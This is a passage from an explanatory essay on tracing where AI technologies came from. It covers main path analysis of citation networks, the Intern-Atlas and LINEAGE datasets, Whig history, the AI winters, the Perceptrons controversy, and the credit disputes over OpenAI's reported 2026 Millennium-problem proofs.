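2. **The unit.** Define it, give an example, and say when one project counts as several events.
3. **The evidence for a link.** Hindsight's teams sometimes accepted a group's claim to an invention without a patent or other document, provided its managers agreed. That was good enough for studying how laboratories work, but it is too weak to establish lineage.
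4. **The cut-off, and at least two alternatives.** Report the result for all of them. If the conclusion changes between 20 years and 50, that is a finding in itself.
5. **The categories.** Say whether "basic" refers to the researcher's motive, the funder's motive or the content of the work. Two people should sort the events separately and report how often they disagreed.
6. **The limit on searching.** Hindsight's teams estimated that they had covered 20% of the events behind the C-141 transport aircraft and over 95% of those behind the mines. The team on the Minuteman II missile noted that companies had been quicker than government laboratories to supply records, since they had a commercial motive to show their contribution. A tracer should therefore list the leads that went unexplored, and why.
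7. **A failure to compare.** Hindsight's teams did not study failures, partly because they found them hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, yet it was one of their richest sources of technology for other weapons. Tracing an unsuccessful rival by the same rules would show whether its ancestry looked any less promising.

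## Following the citations

Project Hindsight's teams had to ask engineers where each idea had come from. For published research, reference lists already contain part of the answer. A computer can turn those lists into a citation network, where every paper is a point and a line joins two papers if one cites the other. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) reports that the network behind Moderna's coronavirus vaccine contains more than 112,000 documents. With a network that large, a tracer also needs a way to choose which documents to read.

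### What a citation shows

A citation shows that whoever wrote the later paper had heard of the earlier one, but not that they used it. Researchers also cite papers as background, to credit a dataset, to name a competing method they outperformed, or as a courtesy to a colleague who may review their work. A missing citation shows even less, because people forget where they came across an idea or pick it up in conversation.

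Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff (2008) point out in *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite™-based historiograms* that the meaning of a citation depends on the direction in which a researcher reads it. Citations followed forwards in time show a claim spreading to new papers, whereas those followed backwards show how an author in the present has arranged the past. A tracing study follows them backwards, so every reference list it relies on is a short history written by someone who knew how their project had turned out and had little reason to mention the leads that came to nothing.

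Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff studied papers on fullerenes, carbon molecules discovered in 1985, and on the related nanotubes, discovered in 1991. They looked for points where a field had replaced its older sources with a newer one. They compared reference lists and calculated how surprising a later list would be to someone who expected it to match an earlier one. If a reference has share p in the earlier list and share q in the later one, it contributes q × log₂(q/p) bits, and the total surprise is the sum over all references.

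Suppose a paper from 1990 gives 90% of its references to an old group of papers and 10% to a new group. A paper from 1995 splits its references evenly, and a paper from 2000 gives 10% to the old group and 90% to the new. The 2000 list differs from the 1990 list by 2.54 bits. The change from 1990 to 1995 is 0.74 bits and the change from 1995 to 2000 is 0.53, for a total of 1.27. When the two smaller changes add up to less than the direct one, Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff treat the paper in between as a place where the field rewrote its history. Someone who checks only the 2000 paper's references could then miss the 1990 paper, and would have to follow the 1995 paper's references to find it.

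### Counting the routes

Main path analysis finds the most travelled chain of citations through a field. Hummon and Doreian proposed it in a 1989 paper, which more than 660 papers have since cited, and tried it on the history of DNA research. Their network had only 39 points and 59 links. Its contents came from an account Isaac Asimov published in 1962, so it held only the work that Asimov, who knew the outcome, thought worth including.

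One of the most popular versions has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each cited paper to the paper that cites it, so that the arrows run from older work to newer.
2. Choose a start and an end. If the network has several oldest or newest papers, add an artificial point before or after all of them.
3. For each arrow, count the routes from the start to its older paper and the routes from its newer paper to the end, and multiply the two numbers. The answer is the number of complete routes that use the arrow.
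4. Add up these numbers along each complete route and choose the route with the highest total.

In a made-up network of nine papers, S is the oldest and T the newest. A and B cite S. D cites A and B, and E cites A and D. G and H cite E, J cites G and H, and T cites J. Six routes lead from S to T.

Two routes reach D, one through A and one through B. Two routes lead from E to T, one through G and one through H. The arrow from D to E therefore lies on 2 × 2 = 4 of the six routes. The same multiplication gives the count for each of the other arrows.

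| Arrow | Routes into the older paper | Routes out of the newer paper | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| S to B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A to D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A to E | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D to E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E to G | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| E to H | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| G to J | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| H to J | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| J to T | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The routes S-A-D-E-G-J-T and S-A-D-E-H-J-T tie for the highest total, 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 22, because G and H occupy identical positions. A program that reports a single main path has to break the tie, perhaps by the order in which a file lists the papers. Someone who saw only that path would think G mattered more than H.

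The best route through B totals 20, which is two points too few. B is left out of the history because of one reference out of eleven, the one from E to A. If E cited A only as a courtesy and the tracer deletes that arrow, the best routes through A and B tie at 16. If E had also cited B, they would tie at 26.

An uncited source does more damage. Suppose E took its main idea from D but never cited it. Without the arrow from D to E, neither D nor B lies on any route to T. The method returns a chain through A and E, with no sign that anything is missing.

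The totals also favour roundabout routes, because every extra arrow adds to the sum. The direct route from A to E scores 18 and the route through D scores 22, even if everything E builds on came from A. A group can therefore gain a place on the main path by splitting its work into many small papers.

### One path or many

Price and Evans tested whether the counting is worth the trouble by comparing the traditional method with the longest path, which is simply the route with the most arrows. They first tried both on artificial networks, made by scattering points in a square and joining nearby ones with arrows that run towards one corner. The diagonal is the most direct route across such a square, so they measured how far each method's path lay from it. In networks of about 15,000 points, the average distance was 4.0 spacings for the traditional main path and 5.1 for the longest path, where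 a spacing is the typical gap between neighbouring points. The traditional method did slightly better, though Price and Evans consider the difference small. Their assumption that ideas also take something like the most direct route is a conjecture.

They then studied 22 real networks, ranging from the 39-point DNA history to 3.8 million American patents, and including physics papers, Supreme Court decisions, the documents behind eight vaccines and the dependencies between software packages. In each network they found every document that lies on any longest path, and checked how much of the traditional main path was in this set. The set contained at least 94% of the main path in half of the networks, but only 10% for a set of computer science papers and 5% for a dengue vaccine. When they used a variant of main path analysis that adds up the logarithms of the counts, the set contained the whole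 path in 20 of the 22 networks.

Price and Evans conclude that the traditional method has no advantage for routine work. They recommend reading all the documents on any longest path, because a single path leaves out many others that score nearly as well. For the Ebola vaccine Zabdeno, this gives 201 documents out of 153,448.

Their warning about single paths is convincing. In the network of nine papers, four routes tie for the longest, with six arrows each. Together they include B, G and H, but also every other paper, so the remedy doesn't narrow down a network that small.

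Their claim that longest paths capture the same core of a field is less well supported. The traditional method picks 167 documents for Zabdeno, and only 30% of them are among the 201. Extending the list to the best-placed 1% of the network recovers the rest, but leaves about 1,500 documents to read. Agreement between the two methods would prove little anyway, because nobody has a true history of these fields to compare them with. Price and Evans accept that nobody can prove that main path analysis captures how an innovation developed. They add that the many studies supporting it are hard to interpret, since negative results are less likely to be published.

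Rounding errors can also change which path is identified as the main one. The number of routes grows so fast that the total for Moderna's main path has 68 digits, but ordinary computer arithmetic is exact only for whole numbers of up to about 16 digits. Eighteen of the 22 networks needed special arithmetic, so anyone who publishes a main path should say what software produced it.

Patent researchers had noticed the problem with single paths earlier. Park and Magee (2016), in *Tracing technological development trajectories*, argue that a history of light-emitting diodes would be unrealistic if it left out the blue ones, and that existing methods can make such omissions. They start from the patents whose content survives best in the newest ones, and search backwards and forwards from each. If a patent cites four earlier ones, each of the four gets a quarter of the credit. For solar cells, their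 method reduced 5,203 patents to 159, few enough for a person to read.

When credit is split equally among a patent's citations, needless citations distort the trace. If a patent cites only its two real sources, each gets half the credit. Adding two needless citations cuts each real source's share to a quarter.

### Links with reasons attached

Main path analysis treats every citation alike. In *Intern-Atlas*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort citations by what the later paper did with the earlier one. Their map covers 1,030,314 AI papers from 1965 to 2025 and has 9,410,201 labelled links. They built it mainly for AI systems that do research, but people can also use it to trace where a technology came from.

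For each paper, the model reads the introduction and the method section, along with the titles and abstracts of the works cited. It gives every citation one of seven labels: the later paper extends, improves, replaces or adapts the earlier method, uses it as a component, compares its own method with it, or mentions it as background. Only the first four count as descent.

The model then goes back to every citation that isn't background and copies passages that describe the problem the later paper tackled, how it solved it and what it gave up in return. A simple program deletes the link if the copied passages do not appear word for word in the paper, if the dates are in the wrong order, or if the two papers are already linked in the opposite direction.

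The quotations are the most useful part for someone tracing a technology, who can read them and decide whether each link is real. The program can confirm only that the quoted words exist, not that they justify the label. Wu and colleagues call every link with a quotation "causal", which is too generous, because some of these links come from papers that only compared their results with someone else's.

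To test the map, the team collected 133 chains of methods from 30 survey articles. A language model extracted the chains, and researchers corrected them against the surveys. Intern-Atlas contained 91.0% of the methods in the surveys. For 89.7% of the relations between methods, it had a route from the earlier method to the later one, and 92.0% of these routes had the right meaning, so roughly 83% of the relations passed both checks.

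The team also tested how well a search of the map could rebuild whole chains of methods, starting from just one. The team's own search procedure recovered 84.8% of the methods and 79.0% of the steps between them. The best of the simpler searches recovered 44.9% and 23.2%, so the result depends heavily on the search procedure as well as on the map's contents.

These are good scores, but they mostly measure how much of the expected history the search found, and extra material lowers them only a little. In one example, the reference chain was five image-recognition networks, from VGG to ConvNeXt V2. The search found all five in the right order, but it also put Caffe, a software toolkit, at the beginning and a paper that had only used ConvNeXt V2 at the end. The surveys were also written by experts who knew which methods had succeeded, so a high score shows that Intern-Atlas agrees with the field's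 own account, which may be Whig history.

The labels are the weakest part. The model that built the map chose the right label 70.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a stronger model the team used for checking. If the errors were independent, all four labels in a chain of four links would be right about a quarter of the time. Some mistakes do little harm, because confusing "extends" with "improves" still shows that one paper built on another. Others could make a paper that was only mentioned in passing look like an ancestor. The team told the model to avoid the background label in borderline cases, and relied on later steps to remove the mistakes.

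The map also includes about 3.2 million cited works only as placeholders, with no text, so a chain that reaches one of them can't continue to that work's own sources. This cut-off is easy to overlook. It wasn't chosen for historical reasons, and it affects older work and work from other fields most.

### Rivals as ancestors

*LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) links two papers when the experiments in one compare its method with an earlier method from the other, and it calls the earlier paper an ancestor. Whether a paper makes such a comparison is a narrower question than whether its method "extends" another, and it is easier to answer because it takes less judgement. On 150 papers that people had labelled by hand, LINEAGE's automatic extraction found 93.7% of the comparisons, and 92.2% of those it reported were correct.

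LINEAGE, released in November 2026, tests search systems. It draws on 121,048 papers from 17 AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, joined by 164,948 links. The team picked 10,000 papers and wrote eight queries about each, such as its title or a few keywords about its topic. A system has to return the paper's ancestors and descendants, about eight papers on average. The table shows the share of correct papers that each system returned in its first 20 results on the same 800 queries.

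| System | How it searches | Share of correct papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding (4B) | Matches papers by meaning | 32.7% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | An AI agent that rewrites its queries and selects results | 31.9% |
| BM25 | Matches words | 23.1% |
| Google Search | Searches academic websites | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | A language model with web search | 7.2% |

Wu and colleagues call the agent the strongest system, but their main comparison is between its score on these 800 queries and other systems' scores on all 80,000. On the same 800 queries, Qwen3-Embedding, the search tool the agent used, did slightly better by itself.

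On average, about two of the agent's 20 results were correct. No system could have averaged more than about eight, because there were usually no more correct papers to find. The 14 systems that searched the benchmark's own collection found, on average, 28% of the correct papers one link away, 14% of those two links away and 7% of those three links away. A search system that finds a method's immediate rivals may therefore be little help in tracing a longer history.

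The test is harsh in some ways. The 14 systems had access to only the title and abstract of each paper, while the comparisons that defined the right answers were often in the experimental sections. Google and the language models had to search the web instead of the collection. Newer models than GPT-5.4 have also come out since. The low scores are better evidence that abstracts are a poor guide to where a paper's ideas came from than that AI cannot trace them.

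LINEAGE has a more basic limitation for anyone studying where a technology came from. Researchers often compare their method with another because they want to beat it, and they may have taken nothing from it. The links therefore show competition, and anyone tracing an idea needs other evidence that it was passed on. The team warns against reading the links as a complete map of scientific influence.

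It also removed many genuine comparisons. Widely used methods had joined separate families of papers into very large groups, which made the search test too vague, so the team split the groups and lost about 31% of the links. That made sense for a search test, but a historian would particularly want to know about methods that everyone used.

Still, tables of results help counter hindsight because they include competing methods that lost, while main paths and surveys tend to keep the methods that led to later work. Someone who wants to know what the alternatives were in 2019 could start with the methods used for comparison in that year's papers.

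### How the errors show

Padded and courtesy citations add false ancestors, which make a technology look better prepared than it was and help the argument that it was always coming. None of these studies measured how common such citations are. A tracer can look for their effect by deleting the citations on a path one at a time and rerunning the method, as with the arrow from A to E. If a paper is on the path because of a single reference, the tracer should read the passage that contains it. A source described and adapted in the method section is a much better candidate for a real ancestor than one listed with six others in the introduction.

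Uncited sources, by contrast, make a technology look as if it came from nowhere. The usual sign is a paper that seems to have no ancestors, or two very similar methods with no chain of citations between them. None of the methods here can supply the missing link, because they all depend on reference lists. So do the maps of AI that historians have made from works that later papers cite together. The Intern-Atlas team had to add some relations by hand, including cases where one method had inspired another without a formal citation. Uncited sources matter most when researchers disagree about credit, as they do about the ancestry of the transformer.

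Citation records are also less reliable for recent years. The newest papers have had little time to collect citations, so there is little data for choosing which of them belong on a main path. Park and Magee partly correct for this by scoring each patent against others of its own generation as well as against the whole field.

Older work also gets too little credit because authors often cite the latest version of an idea instead of the original. Intern-Atlas adds to this bias. When it searches for ancestors, it gives full weight to links that span one to three years, but a weight of only 0.3 to links that span 15 years or more. The team based these weights on AI papers published after 2015. They suit a field that builds on recent results, but they penalize an idea that went unused for twenty years before becoming important. LINEAGE contains no papers from before 2018, so it leaves out the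 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

A researcher can test for this bias by ending the citation network several years earlier and running the same method again. If the path through the older papers changes, the apparent importance of those papers depended on later citations.

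## Finding what citations leave out

Main path analysis can only use the citations that authors chose to include. To find what they left out, historians of AI use other records, such as old textbooks, society membership figures and interviews with people who took part. A history that omits failed approaches makes modern AI look inevitable, while one that omits the earlier work it grew out of, or the names that work went by, makes it look as if it came from nowhere.

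### Whig history

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the first kind of omission in his 1931 book *The Whig Interpretation of History*. The Whigs were a British political party, and Butterfield was writing about historians who told England's past as a steady advance towards the liberties they enjoyed. They sorted people into friends and enemies of progress, and their story was "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Historians now use the term Whig history for any account that presents the past as progress towards the present and leaves out what lost.

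One of Butterfield's examples was religious liberty, which Whig historians credited to the Protestant reformers of the sixteenth century. Butterfield argued that the reformers wanted toleration no more than the Catholics did. Religious liberty came out of a long conflict between them that neither side had planned, so a historian who follows only the Protestants can't explain it.

He blamed much of the trouble on abridgement. A historian who has to shorten the story will naturally keep whatever led to later developments, and a table of AI milestones is a very short history.

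The remedy is to start at an early date and trace every approach people were pursuing then, including those they later abandoned. The first step is to list the competing approaches at that date, much as an investigator lists possible outcomes to counter hindsight bias. The second is to find out what became of each one and, if people gave it up, when and why.

### Forward from 1985

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, has written a history of AI from 1955 onward in five columns for the magazine Communications of the ACM, listed in *History of AI* (2025). The third, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, covers the 1980s, when expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts, seemed to be the most promising kind of AI.

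To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that led to it and asked the expert what to change. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders to the computer maker DEC into working configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

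A student of the time would hardly have heard of neural networks. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. The eight people who wrote them all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Marvin Minsky of MIT had supervised three of their doctorates. Minsky was a leader of the symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to logical rules that people write. Patrick Winston's textbook of 1977, the most widely adopted, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two subjects that now depend on them. In its main rival (1983), Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that started from random networks, because "none of them have met with any degree of success".

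Rich's verdict was fair in 1983. Textbooks show what teachers thought worth teaching. They are good evidence of what a newcomer could have known but poor evidence of what researchers were doing. The table compares neural networks with four other approaches from the mid-1980s and includes their later history, taken from Haigh's column.

| Approach | Backers in the mid-1980s | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
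| Expert systems | Start-ups, large companies and several governments | Most companies could not maintain them |
| Cyc, a hand-written store of everyday knowledge | An American industrial consortium | Missed its original aim. A private company still develops it, with 30 million rules |
| A self-driving military vehicle | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987, though related work at Carnegie Mellon University helped later projects |
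| Speech recognition | DARPA | Progressed well |
| Neural networks | A minority outside the AI mainstream | Returned to prominence in the 2010s as deep learning |

Nothing in the middle column would have led an observer to bet on the last row.

Observers also could not easily have seen that expert systems would fail. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality people disputed, led to impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups with university connections. Databases spread through the business world, but companies that bought expert systems found that a product meant to automate expertise required them to hire new experts. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

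One insider, Drew McDermott of Yale University, did describe the collapse in advance. Introducing a conference panel in 1984, he sketched a worst case in which, within five years, the autonomous vehicles would not run, the start-ups would fail and nobody could get money for AI. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade this was happening just as McDermott had described. But McDermott had offered it as a warning and called it unlikely, so it doesn't fully count as a dated forecast.

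People in the 1980s also told a Whig history of AI. Rich wrote that one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years was that intelligence requires knowledge, which made expert systems look like the natural next step. Popular histories now tend to treat the same twenty years as a delay before neural networks succeeded. Both versions draw on the same period, but the writers selected different events because they knew different outcomes.

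### Work under another name

McDermott's worst case included a backlash in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Something like this happened when work on neural networks revived in the 1980s. By then "AI" had come to mean the symbolic approach, so researchers pursued neural networks as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". According to Haigh, "AI" has only in the last few years come to refer mainly to deep learning and systems that generate text or pictures.

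Haigh tracked the name with Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. "Artificial intelligence" spiked in the 1980s, when "expert systems" became just as common, and both fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining. Similarly, no one won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for AI under sixteen selection committees in a row, from 1995 to 2010.

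Someone who searches old newspapers or library catalogues for "artificial intelligence" will therefore find a boom, a gap of about twenty years and then deep learning, apparently out of nowhere. To fill the gap, they have to search for the methods ("neural network", "backpropagation", "handwriting recognition") and follow particular researchers as the names for their work change.

The word counts don't prove that the work continued, since they would look much the same if the research had stopped. Haigh gives the renaming only a closing paragraph in this column. Stronger evidence would require counting the research itself.

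### Two camps on a map

For *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, in February 2018 for the vocabulary of two rival camps. Terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Boltzmann machine" returned 106,278 publications from the connectionist (neural-network) camp. Terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "knowledge representation" returned 65,522 from the symbolic camp. To chart the balance of influence over time, they compared how many publications from each set other researchers cited in each period.

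They also made a map from co-citations. Two authors are co-cited when a later paper cites both, so the map groups people whom later researchers thought of together. The team collected the 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", took the 100 most cited authors and linked those often cited together. A program that looks for tightly connected groups divided the network into two.

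Cardon and colleagues attribute the division to a long conflict in which the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" the researchers who worked on neural networks. On their account, deep learning does not descend straightforwardly from AI, because its developers used large amounts of data and computing power to revive the adaptive machine, an older idea from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that flourished in the 1940s and 1950s.

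This complicates the reply that modern AI was seventy years in the making. The count usually starts in 1955, when the name "artificial intelligence" was coined, but the founders who dominated the field under that name backed the camp that competed with neural networks. Neural networks have a history of about the same length, and most of it happened outside the famous AI laboratories.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because programs of this kind will find groups in almost any network. People who work on different problems cite different authors even when there is no hostility between them, so evidence of the conflict has to come from the written history. The search terms were also imperfect, since "lisp" on the symbolic list is a speech impediment as well as a programming language and could match unrelated papers.

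The three totals can be used to check Haigh's point about names. Even if all 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" were connectionist, 78,622 of the 106,278 connectionist publications, or about 74%, would still lack the phrase in their titles, abstracts and keywords. A search of the database for "artificial intelligence" would therefore have missed at least that share of the work on neural networks. The same calculation for the symbolic camp gives at least 58%. Researchers on both sides often left the label off, but the totals can't show that one side avoided it on purpose, because a paper about a particular method doesn't need to name its field.

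### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Historians agree that, at least in the United States and Britain, AI went through a "winter", a long slump in funding and confidence, after the expert systems boom. In South Korea, funding and publications kept rising into the early 1990s. Many accounts also include an earlier winter, from about 1974 to 1980.

The case for the earlier winter rests on funding cuts. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who opposed funding ambitious work on machine intelligence, and the usual story is that British support then collapsed. In the same year, according to Haigh, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. That agency had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, so AI researchers had good reason to worry.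 The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge gives this account in his introduction to the field.

Haigh rejects the story that the Lighthill report caused a first AI winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the second of his columns in Communications of the ACM. He notes that the Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing funding from one controversial laboratory, in Edinburgh, and that nobody has shown how the report could have caused an international collapse. He also looks at two measures of the field's size.

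One measure is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The other is the Ngram Viewer, in which "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most accounts call a golden age.

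These figures are convincing evidence of how many people were interested in AI, but much weaker evidence about money, which is the main subject of the conventional account. Joining a society costs little, and the group itself said that many of its readers worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them. Haigh accepts that researchers at the few laboratories that depended on the Pentagon may have suffered. He adds that these researchers gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why a bad decade for them is remembered as a bad decade for everyone. Yearly totals of AI grants would settle the question, but Haigh doesn't give any. Until somebody compiles them, the safest reading is that money became scarcer in Britain and at some leading American laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing.

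Exaggerating the AI winters makes later events look more sudden. If research had really stopped twice, each revival would seem to have started from almost nothing.

### The official story of the perceptron

Many histories also say that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert ended research on neural networks in 1969 by proving, in their book *Perceptrons*, that such networks could not work. The perceptron was an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed with US Navy funding. In its simplest form, it had one layer of adjustable weights.

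A small example shows the kind of limit Minsky and Papert established. A unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights a and b, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold t. It should switch on only when exactly one input is 1.

1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be less than 0.
2. When only one input is 1, the unit must switch on, so a and b must each be greater than t.
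3. When both inputs are 1, the total is a + b. This is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights lets a one-layer network solve the problem, but a network with a second layer can solve it. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, a second detects that both are, and a third switches on if the first is on and the second is off. So the proof applies only to networks with one layer. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", but they did not prove this. Researchers at the time lacked a good way to train the extra layers.

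In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran used documents and interviews with participants to investigate how the stronger version became accepted. He found that specialists could interpret the proofs in several ways, and that neural network researchers knew about the limits but didn't think them fatal. In his view, the interpretation that the whole approach had to be abandoned won because the symbolic camp was gaining money, posts and authority at the same time, and this interpretation justified how that camp distributed them. A few people kept working on neural networks anyway. When the approach revived in the late 1980s, its supporters rewrote the official history to present *Perceptrons*, previously treated as the last word on neural networks, as a result about single-layer networks.

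Olazaran's interviewees were recalling events from about twenty years earlier and knew how things had turned out, so hindsight bias may have affected their memories. There were also technical reasons to doubt neural networks, which his explanation shouldn't lead us to overlook. Training large networks takes data and computing power that nobody had in 1969, and Cardon and colleagues treat both as central to the later revival.

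A citation alone doesn't show why a work was cited. A paper from 1975 might cite *Perceptrons* to explain why its author had ignored neural networks, while one from 1988 might cite it to explain what its author had overcome.

### When several people find the same thing

Histories sometimes leave out a person who made the same discovery as somebody more famous. When two or more people reach the same result independently, sociologists call it a multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Later authors often cite only one discoverer, so the other drops out of the citation network, along with the sources that person used. Many disputes about credit in AI are like this, including several involving the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

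In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 discoveries that two or more people made independently. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 such discoveries. These lists seem to strongly support the view that a technology was always coming, because if one inventor hadn't developed it, another would have.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that they support it less than they seem to. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples get several hands, some one and some none. The table compares the result expected by chance with Merton and Barber's cases.

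| Number of people reaching for the apple, or making the discovery | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Not in the list |
| One | 368 | Not in the list |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

Price could choose the number of apples, so the match in the totals means little, but the proportions also match well, except in the last two rows. In his model, chance produces many multiples while leaving more than a third of the apples unpicked. Because Merton and Barber collected only multiples, their list can't show how common multiples are among all discoveries.

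The discoveries may also not have been the same. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, studied a dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy in the 1830s and 1840s and found that they had said quite different things. Later readers could see one discovery in all their work because they already knew what to look for.

When two people independently make the same discovery, it shows that the ingredients were available to more than one person, which is evidence against the idea that the discovery had no precursors. It also suggests that the result would not have been delayed for long if either of them had missed it. But it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the result twenty years earlier.

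The discoverers must also have worked independently, which can be hard to establish. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems. It proved that the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the company had used a group of 10,000 AI agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related questions for about a year.

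The dates come from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had key results on simpler fluid equations by 15 August, building on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. OpenAI says that it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and had its proof on 5 September. Even without any mathematics, such a rumour is valuable because a competitor learns from it which problems are worth the effort. On a list like Merton's, though, the two results would pass for a multiple discovery. The two sides disagree about their private communications. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, along with other companies' models, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the affair raises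 the question of whether researchers can safely use the big laboratories' tools on unpublished work.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Seven weeks later a second Millennium problem raised the question of credit again, this time for older work. Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954, describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists had used it successfully for decades through approximations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory made mathematical sense in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this for the pure theory, which contains the force fields but no matter. The other half of the problem, proving that there is a "mass gap" (a minimum energy needed to excite the field), remained open.

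Antipov (2026) outlines the proof's method in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, an article for a Russian technology site. The proof divides space and time into a lattice of cells, describes the fields on it, and then shrinks the cells until the lattice becomes continuous. Earlier attempts had serious problems with this last step.

The proof seemed sudden partly because few people had been trying. 4gravitons (2026) explains in the blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* that most physicists didn't know enough mathematics for the problem, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and neither could easily build a career on it. Even so, OpenAI had competition here too, from Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who were using AI on the same problem.

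OpenAI sent the proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross instead of publishing it, and Gross formed a committee with four other experts. The committee first checked that the proof's formal definitions matched the meanings physicists and mathematicians normally use, as Douglas and colleagues explained on 3 November. A week later the committee published a positive assessment, according to Antipov's *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (2026).

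The committee's fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026), reports two shortcomings. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The second shortcoming was that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

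Douglas and colleagues don't name the earlier work. They also don't say whether OpenAI's material failed to cite it at all or cited it without making clear how much the proof drew on it.

There are two obvious candidates for the work left out. nLab's *Tadeusz Bałaban*, an entry in an online reference work for mathematicians, lists the papers in which Bałaban studied Yang–Mills theory on a lattice. Those on the four-dimensional theory, from 1987 and 1988, deal with what happens as the cells shrink, the step where earlier attempts at a full proof had failed. In 1993 Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor published a different construction of the four-dimensional theory, restricted to a limited volume. Bałaban's work looks the likelier source because OpenAI's proof also uses a lattice. But a shared method is only a reason to look for a link, and nobody on the committee has said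 publicly that the missing work was Bałaban's.

A machine-checked proof gives little help in finding what citations leave out. OpenAI's Lean proof fully explains why the theorem is true, but it doesn't record where the ideas came from. The proof was so long and complicated, according to Antipov, that the committee used an OpenAI model to study the code. Its members admitted that they didn't yet fully understand the proof, and people who don't understand a proof can't say exactly which earlier work it draws on.

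The question can still be answered, because on 25 November the committee also released all the remaining OpenAI material it held. A tracer could do the following:

1. List the earlier work that specialists considered important before 2026. Two members of the committee had written such accounts long before the proof. Arthur Jaffe wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten in 2000, and Michael Douglas has tracked progress on it for about twenty years.
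2. Search OpenAI's written proof for each of those works, and note what it says about them.
3. Compare the hardest steps with the older papers, looking for distinctive constructions that two people would be unlikely to invent separately.
4. Ask OpenAI whether its model looked up any of the papers while it worked.

Starting from lists made before the outcome guards against hindsight bias. If Bałaban's papers turn out to be the missing source, the proof had a clear precursor, but specialists had been able to read those papers for almost forty years without completing the proof.

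## Tracing ChatGPT back to its sources

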